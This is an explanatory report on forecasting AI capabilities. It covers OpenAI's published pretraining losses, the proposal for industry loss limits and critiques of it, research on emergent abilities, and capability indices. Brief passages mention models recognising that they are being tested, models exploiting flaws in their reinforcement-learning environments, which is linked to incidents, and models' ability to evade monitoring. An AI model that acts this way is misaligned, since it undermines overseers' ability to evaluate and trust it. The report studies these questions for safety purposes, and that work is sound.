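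Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's own models for the first time. He calls the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values, and *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the skills that came with them.

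| Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Model or abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Expert-level hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

These small changes in the probability of each token multiply over a passage of text. The 0.23 fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about 10 billion times more probable.

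The last row of the table is Pachocki's forecast, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects that by then current methods of checking a model's aims will work less well, and models will recognize more often that they are in a test.

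For this reason he wants developers to agree on common limits. Each company would commit not to go beyond a level defined by loss and other measurements until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies would then set the next limit. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea the same day.

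*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it is not tied to tests that anyone could act on, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows its floor, the E in the scaling law. If the floor is 0.60 on OpenAI's data, a model at 0.76 can improve by only 0.16, and reaching 0.70 would use up more than a third of that. If the floor is 0.30, the same step would use up only about an eighth of the remaining 0.46.

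### Comparing loss between companies

Pretraining losses are hard to compare between models mainly because of *tokenizers*, the programs that split text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Each company makes its own tokenizer and changes it from time to time. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives the number of distinct tokens as about 50,000 for GPT-3 and 100,000 for GPT-4.

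Suppose two companies' models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one company's tokenizer splits the sentence into 12 tokens, its model's loss per token is 1.0. If the other company's tokenizer splits it into 16, the loss per token is 0.75. If companies had to stop training once loss per token fell below 0.8, only the second company would have to stop, although its model predicts the sentence no better.

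Davidmanheim points out that this would affect Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI and so gets a lower loss per token. Several OpenAI employees replied, probably correctly, that the figures are easy to adjust. If the sentence has 60 characters, both models have a loss of 0.2 per character. The companies would also need to measure loss on the same text, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared test set.

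### The faster fall in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased model (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

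The old trend would have been a poor guide to 2026. Extending it from February to November would have predicted a fall in loss of less than 0.02, while the new line falls by about 0.12. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

This does not mean that OpenAI's own forecasts failed. METR's lines relate loss to the date, whereas a scaling law relates it to compute, and OpenAI may have known roughly what each run's final loss would be before starting it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against compute. Without that plot, people outside the company cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

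One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's lines, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Larger runs followed. If this is right, part of the fall in loss came from a backlog that OpenAI can use up only once, and the loss may soon fall more slowly. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

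The faster rate could last if AI systems are doing a growing share of the research that lowers the loss. Pachocki writes that a similar avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them.

The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, has raised this concern, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact but does not rule it out. There are two specific worries:

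- The test set consists of code, and developers have put more emphasis on code when training recent models. Their loss on code could therefore fall faster than their loss on other text.
- OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has more distinct tokens and so tends to split a text into fewer of them, which raises the loss per token. That could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the earlier line look too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall afterwards.

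Anthropic's figures give some support to the idea that the change is real. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was almost flat. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, measures its loss on its own code, so a growing emphasis on code could affect both companies' curves.

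If the models were improving much faster, one might expect a similar bend in their test results. METR sees none in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, each of which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested a reason, which they present only as a hypothesis. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. METR thinks the balance between lowering the loss and improving this skill has shifted from one OpenAI model to the next. An index could therefore rise steadily even as the source of the progress changes.

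### Different abilities at the same loss

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's openness. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees several drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

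The main limitation of pretraining loss is that it does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table gives examples from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's own capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
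| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, yet it scored 12 points lower. If companies had agreed not to train models to a loss below 0.89, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 but could still have trained o3, the more capable model.

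The same pattern appears across the industry. The research group Epoch AI found that, after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for most of that time. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older.

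Loss is still relevant. Anthropic's curve includes three models that the company had not released, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the recent progress is reflected in pretraining loss. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and measure, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers, then fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on Epoch's index from its pretraining loss and release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores.

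Among models with equal loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. That weakens the worry about OpenAI's use of code, at least for open-weight models.

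If this estimate applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does apply. The models in the study came from developers who were free to improve both pretraining and post-training. A limit on loss would give developers more reason to work on post-training, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss. That progress can also be uneven. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher, which is more than two years of progress at Ivanov's rate if the two indices use similar scales. The scales appear similar, since the scores of o1 and o3 on Epoch's index are within 2 points of their scores on Anthropic's.

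### Ways around a limit on loss

Kaplan expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks could make AI less safe. A model can learn to exploit flaws in its reinforcement learning environments. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

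A company could also raise its measured loss without making the model less useful. Nobody gains from a false reading in a flutter test, but a company close to a limit would gain from a misleadingly high loss. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable.

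An auditor would notice the missing letter, but other changes could be harder to spot. Suppose a company changes a model so that it takes 10% of the probability in each prediction and spreads it evenly over all possible tokens. The tokens keep the same order from most to least likely, so a user who always takes the most likely one gets the same text. The loss rises by about 0.105, which would take a model from 0.76 to about 0.865 and make it look only slightly better than GPT-4.5. This trick is simple to reverse once someone finds it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try to recover the hidden ability through further training. They worry more about changes that could have an honest purpose, such as a new tokenizer or a training goal other than predicting the next token.

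Their other main concern is that research would continue while the limit was in force, so companies would discover better training methods and leave them unused. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, the loss could fall very quickly, and a rival that stole the methods could use them at once. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn them into better AI researchers than any human. Those systems could help build still more capable AI without breaking the limit.

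They still support the proposal if a reasonable outside body decides whether companies comply. They argue that even an incomplete limit would gain some time, and that companies could improve the rules later. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, is more critical and would rather limit compute.

A limit on compute has its own weakness, because some of the most capable models can fall below it. In the same week, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate how much compute its models need. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this figure includes post-training and is bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring very large computing centers.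 Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, cautions that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

Pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods that a measure of compute misses. If researchers find a method that needs a tenth of the compute, a company can train a much stronger model without coming any closer to a limit on compute. The company would still measure a lower loss, so a limit on loss would apply.

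### Why nobody knows which ability comes next

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, raised a more basic objection. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale.

The published record supports him. OpenAI matched abilities to losses only after it had the models. In 2023 nobody could have known from the number 0.76 that results on open mathematical problems would begin there rather than at 0.85 or 0.65. An older comment on GPT-3, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, makes the same complaint about a different loss scale, on which a model at 0.80 was useful and one at 0.90 was largely useless for no obvious reason. Du (2024) found that some abilities appear only once the loss is low enough, and concluded that researchers cannot predict all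 of a model's abilities from models with a higher loss. Reactor operators, by contrast, know from the theory of chain reactions what k = 1 means before anyone builds the reactor.

Predicting pretraining loss is like predicting how much of a drug will reach the blood. AI developers do it well, probably better than drug companies predict exposure, but predicting what a model can do at a given loss is a separate problem.

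A limit can be useful even if nobody knows what lies beyond it. Reactor engineers stop at their hold points without expecting a failure at any particular power level. One advantage of using loss to set hold points for AI is that a developer can calculate before a run whether it will cross the limit. Another is that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica notes. Pachocki's proposal asks companies to stop at an agreed loss value and improve their monitoring before going on.

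But hold points protect people only if little can change between one and the next. Engineers can tell from a reactor's power how much heat the equipment will have to handle. With AI, the step from GPT-4o to o3 lowered the loss by about 0.002 but raised the capability score by 22 points, so a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in ability. A limit would also have to cover post-training, which companies would need to measure some other way.

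It is also unclear how anyone would choose the value. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 comes from extending recent progress, and a dangerous capability could appear at 0.74, or at 0.76 after better post-training. Yudkowsky's objection would be much weaker if someone correctly predicted the loss at which a specific ability would appear. OpenAI's next models could provide such a test, but Pachocki has not named an ability to look for.

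## Predicting which abilities a larger model will have

A straightforward way to predict whether a larger model could, for instance, break into a company's network is to test smaller models and extend the trend in their scores. In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere reported that this doesn't work for many abilities, because scores stay flat as models get larger until the ability appears.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

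*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. In these examples, the score stays near the level of guessing over a wide range of training compute, then rises steeply.

| Ability | Model that first showed it | Training compute (operations) |
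|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

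The last row shows that a flat line can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on this task, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

Model families also differ in how much compute they need before an ability appears. Simple arithmetic appeared at about 2 × 10²² operations in GPT-3 but at about 10²³ in LaMDA, an earlier Google model. Wei and colleagues add that better training data could make an ability appear sooner. Developers who have seen an ability appear in one family therefore can't assume it will appear at the same amount of compute in the next.

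### How scoring can create a jump

Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that most of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer succeeds with probability p²⁰.

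| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but a graph of the right-hand column makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.08% chance of success on each of 100 questions will almost certainly score zero, the same as a model with no ability.

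The team tested this by having GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As the models got larger, their scores jumped if the team counted only fully correct answers, but rose smoothly if it graded the same answers by how far the digits were from the correct ones. After adding many more test questions, the team also found that even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right.

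BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, supplied many of the original examples of emergent abilities. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models gave the right answer a higher probability as scale increased, even while their scores stayed at the level of guessing. But they pointed out that this did not show at what scale the scores would start to rise.

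### What the explanation leaves open

The Stanford paper established that a sudden rise in a score is not evidence of a sudden change in the model. It also gives forecasters a useful method, which is to measure the accuracy of each step and extrapolate that instead of the score. The forecast has to be very accurate, though. If a forecaster predicts 95% accuracy per step and the true figure is 97%, the model will complete 54% of the 20-step answers correctly instead of the predicted 36%.

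Some harms are all or nothing. A break-in that needs 20 correct steps fails if any one of them fails, so the rise from 1% to 36% is real for the company under attack, even if the model improved smoothly. A model can also be dangerous while its score is still low. If it succeeds 1% of the time and an attacker can try 100 times undetected, the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting in.

Partial credit is useful only if it measures progress towards the whole task. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) criticizes one of the Stanford paper's scores, which averages the error in each digit. If the question is 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 31 get the same score, although 22 is off by 1 and 31 is off by 10. Inventing a score that rises smoothly is easier than knowing in advance which such score will predict success on the full task.

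Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability they gave to the right answer, and still found that performance began to improve only once a model's loss fell below a certain level.

Chance may explain some of these jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in size and random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful networks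 grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

The team found a similar split in real language models. They took models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset some of the final layers to random values, and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the smaller model scored near zero, while others scored at or above 25%, the level expected from guessing. All copies of the larger model scored around that level or higher. The two groups also appeared under a continuous score, so the grading method had not created them. They differed mostly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format, a much simpler skill than those that concern safety teams.

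If the same thing happens with more serious abilities, AI developers can at best forecast a probability, as drug developers do when they estimate how many volunteers will react badly to a dose. Suppose 30% of training runs at a certain model size would produce some ability. A company that trains one model of that size will probably not see the ability, and may wrongly conclude that it needs a larger model.

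### How a multiple-choice score loses the trend

Multiple-choice tests obscure progress in another way. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied 12 of these tests with five families of models, which had between 70 million and 13 billion parameters. They followed each question through the calculation that produces the score:

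1. The model gives a probability to each of the listed answers, out of everything it could write next.
2. The testers ignore everything except the listed answers, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%.
3. The answer with the largest share counts as the model's choice. It scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

On ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, the probability from the first step rose reliably with compute. The correlation between the logarithm of that probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling in the second step, the correlation was that high for only 40% of the questions, and the third step reduced the share further.

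The trend weakens at the second step because the result now also depends on the wrong answers. The invented figures below show how a larger model can score worse on a question even though it is more likely to write the right answer.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of wrong answer A | 1% | 6% |
| Probability of wrong answer B | 0.5% | 1% |
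| Probability of wrong answer C | 0.5% | 1% |
| Right answer's share of the four | 50% | 33% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

All four probabilities rise in this example, as they usually did in the real tests. A scaling law can predict the first row. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change. In the real tests, the probabilities of wrong answers could differ by several orders of magnitude, even among questions where the right answer had the same probability.

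Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if one of them was nearly as probable as the right answer, so there is no reason for the effects to cancel out. Partial credit helps little, because its usual formula also uses the rescaled probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer to every question, but it is unclear whether those trends could be extrapolated accurately.

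This problem arises only in tests with a fixed list of wrong answers. It did not affect OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, because a program is scored on whether it works, regardless of what else the model might have written.

### How often loss predicts ability

A better test would not always produce a usable trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks for which an earlier study had compared models' scores with their loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped, went up and then down, got worse as the loss fell, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

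Small differences between experiments could change the result. On a test of common sense, one research group's scores went up and down as the loss improved, while another's followed a clean trend. The two groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Two collections of training data seemed equally good for one task when researchers measured the loss on web pages, but one seemed much better when they measured it on computer code.

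Some of these failures reflect weak experiments. On one reading test, the second group's scores showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend was visible across the first group's wider range. The 39% figure also comes from a single set of models and tasks, so it may not apply to the largest models. Still, it means a forecaster cannot assume that a smooth fall in loss will bring a smooth rise in a particular ability. Forecasters have to check each ability separately, which they cannot do until some model has it.

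### Using fine-tuning to reveal an ability early

Researchers have tried to predict an ability by making it appear in models that are normally too weak to show it. They do this by *fine-tuning* the models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that, with fine-tuning, a model starts to do better than guessing after less pretraining, when its loss is still higher. The more examples they used, the earlier the ability appeared.

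To make a forecast, they fine-tune copies of a small model with different numbers of examples, note the loss at which the ability appears each time, and extrapolate to almost no examples. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.10 with 4,000 examples, 2.04 with 1,000 and 1.98 with 250. Each time the number of examples falls by a factor of four, the loss at which the ability appears falls by 0.06. Three more such reductions give about four examples, few enough to include in an ordinary prompt. The forecast is that a model without fine-tuning will show the ability at a loss of about 1.80. The real method fits a curve instead of a straight line:

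E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and the fit determines k, α and C.

The team tested the method on four ordinary benchmarks: MMLU, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, all of which did little or no better than guessing. They then compared the forecasts with 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, which had the abilities. All four forecasts were well within 0.1 of the correct loss.

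They also left out the later versions of the small model to see how early they could make a successful forecast.

| Benchmark | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the compute behind the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| Grammatical judgments | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

These distances are short. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's programming scores from models with a thousandth of its compute, although its task was easier because it was extending a trend that had already begun. The limit of 0.1 for a successful forecast is fairly generous. The team estimates that a model would need to be more than four times the size of Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model to have a loss 0.15 lower.

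The team's most ambitious forecast concerned APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The LLaMA 2 models, with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of its problems. The team predicted that a model of the same kind would start to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because there was no larger LLaMA 2 model to test.

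Snell and colleagues cite dangerous abilities as a reason for their work but did not test any. To apply the method to hacking, a developer would have to name the skill in advance and collect good examples of it. The team also warns that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

The idea resembles the flutter test with a mass attached to the wing, except that fine-tuning brings the boundary closer, so a small model can cross it. Aircraft engineers can calculate the effect of the added mass, but nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning makes an ability appear earlier.

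### Watching for the mechanism behind an ability

Another approach is to look inside the model during training for the parts that an ability will need. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already occurred, a model with this ability can predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". This first requires a component that tracks which token came before each token. Howe measured how strongly this component had formed and used that measurement as the warning signal.

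Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, each with a different random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning signal typically came 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the steps taken before induction appeared. The best rule based on the training loss gave only about 50 steps of warning, because the loss didn't drop until the ability was already forming.

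Howe used half of the runs to set the width of the forecast, then predicted a range of 300 steps for each of the other 15. The ability appeared within the range every time. Without changing the rule, Howe then tested it on two new sets of ten runs. It was right in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language.

A useful warning signal must also avoid false alarms when a model will not gain the ability. To test this, Howe trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. At first the signal gave no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which tracking the previous token was useful for something other than induction. The component that does this now formed in every network, and the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible.

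Howe had prepared a stricter rule, which also required the network to get slightly better at copying repeated text. This rule gave no false alarms in those ten runs, or in any of the 33 runs where induction could not form. With only 33 runs, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

The amount of warning also depended on how Howe trained the network. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, made the gap between the signal and the ability 2.3 times as long. A fixed forecast of 975 steps would then have been badly wrong. Howe noticed that the signal usually came about 84% of the way to the ability, whatever the settings, and revised the rule to use this ratio. With this rule, a signal at step 5,000 means that the ability should appear near step 5,950, and between 5,550 and 6,800. The rule was correct in all five runs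 of a new test.

In related experiments with small image-recognition networks, Howe tuned a forecaster to avoid false alarms in normal runs, but it stopped giving useful warning when the training method changed. This is a serious weakness because companies often change their training methods.

Howe's signal appears during training, before the ability does, much like a neutron count during reactor startup. A developer could use it to decide when to pause a training run, but not to predict before the run whether the ability would appear. Howe also found that the component formed before induction in public models with up to about a billion parameters. None of the experiments involved a dangerous ability.

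For most of the abilities that worry developers, nobody knows which component to watch. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Howe lists not knowing which component to watch as one of the main obstacles to using the method on the largest models. Another is that companies usually train only one model at full scale and have no comparable runs in which the ability could not form, so they cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

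### How far small experiments can reach

The value of small models for early warning depends partly on how small they can be. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with 268 million, about eight times as many as the largest model in the fit. Training a model that much larger takes about 60 times as much compute if the training data grow in proportion.

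The predictions were accurate, but only after an extensive search for good training settings. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, the team could not see a scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings, so a poor choice can hide the trend. The search is feasible because small models take so little compute to train. One run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

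The predictions became unreliable further beyond the sizes the team had measured. Several independent fits, each based on 128 training runs, agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, because their estimates of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute differed widely.

The team forecast loss and did not try to predict a dangerous ability. The forecasts rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at the same loss, even when their size and design differ. Changing the data breaks that link, so a developer that adds a lot of computer code to the training data cannot use its older small models to tell what the new model will be able to do at a given loss.

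### The best score for a given amount of compute

Another way to deal with changes in data and training is to measure how well the best of many finished models perform. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 versions of models that anyone can download. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the *capability boundary*, the score that 98% of the models fall below. This boundary suits safety questions better than an average does, because developers need to know how capable someone could make a model with good post-training.

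The boundary follows an S-shaped curve:

boundary = y₀ + H/(1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the logarithm of the compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, H is the total possible rise, and a and b set the position and steepness of the curve. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary is 83% on an instruction-following test, 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark and 42% on a set of very difficult science questions.

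To check the method, the team divided the models into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next, usually about three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of that size allows as many as 4% of new models to exceed the boundary, twice the intended share. Taking compute into account improved the forecasts only modestly. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points with the curve and 3.6 points with a flat line that ignored compute.

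To avoid extrapolation, the team deliberately tested the curve only within the range of compute it had already measured. This is the main limitation for predicting the next model. The method can estimate what a new model might do with an amount of compute in that range, but the tests give no evidence about a model with more compute than any before it. The six benchmarks measured ordinary skills and knowledge, not dangerous abilities.

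Between 2022 and 2026, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on a difficult test of knowledge, and from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark. A forecast of mathematical ability based on size alone would have failed badly, because much of the change came from better training methods.

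## Extrapolating AI capability scores over time, and the case of hacking

To allow for improvements in training methods, many forecasters plot scores against each model's release date instead of its compute. The date stands in for everything that changes over time, including larger training runs, better methods and more post-training. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of forecast on past results and found that the most accurate one used the release date.

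The date is not a control variable, though, because nobody can hold it steady or raise it in small steps. Nor can a developer use it to predict how one training run will differ from the next. A trend over time can at best predict when the most capable models will reach a certain score, assuming the industry carries on as before.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Models reach the top of most benchmarks within months or a few years, so a single benchmark rarely shows a long trend. A *capability index* combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics for comparing people who have taken different tests, and uses this equation:

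score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

In the paper, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, the equation gives GPT-4o a score of 22% and GPT-5 a score of 79%.

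In practice, researchers work backwards from the scores. The natural logarithm of score/(1 − score) equals a(C − D), which is −1.29 for GPT-4o and 1.35 for GPT-5. Dividing the difference of 2.64 by the slope of 3 gives a capability gap of 0.88. Researchers don't know the slope (a) or the difficulty (D) in advance, so a program searches for the values of a, D and capability (C) that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but the overlaps allow comparisons between models that never took the same one.

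The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch rescales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend gives 4.4 units in October 2028. Because this number is hard to interpret by itself, the team converted it into the length of task a model could complete, and got 17 weeks of human work, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even if the trend holds steady, the forecast covers more than a tenfold range after three years.

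### Measuring ability in human working time

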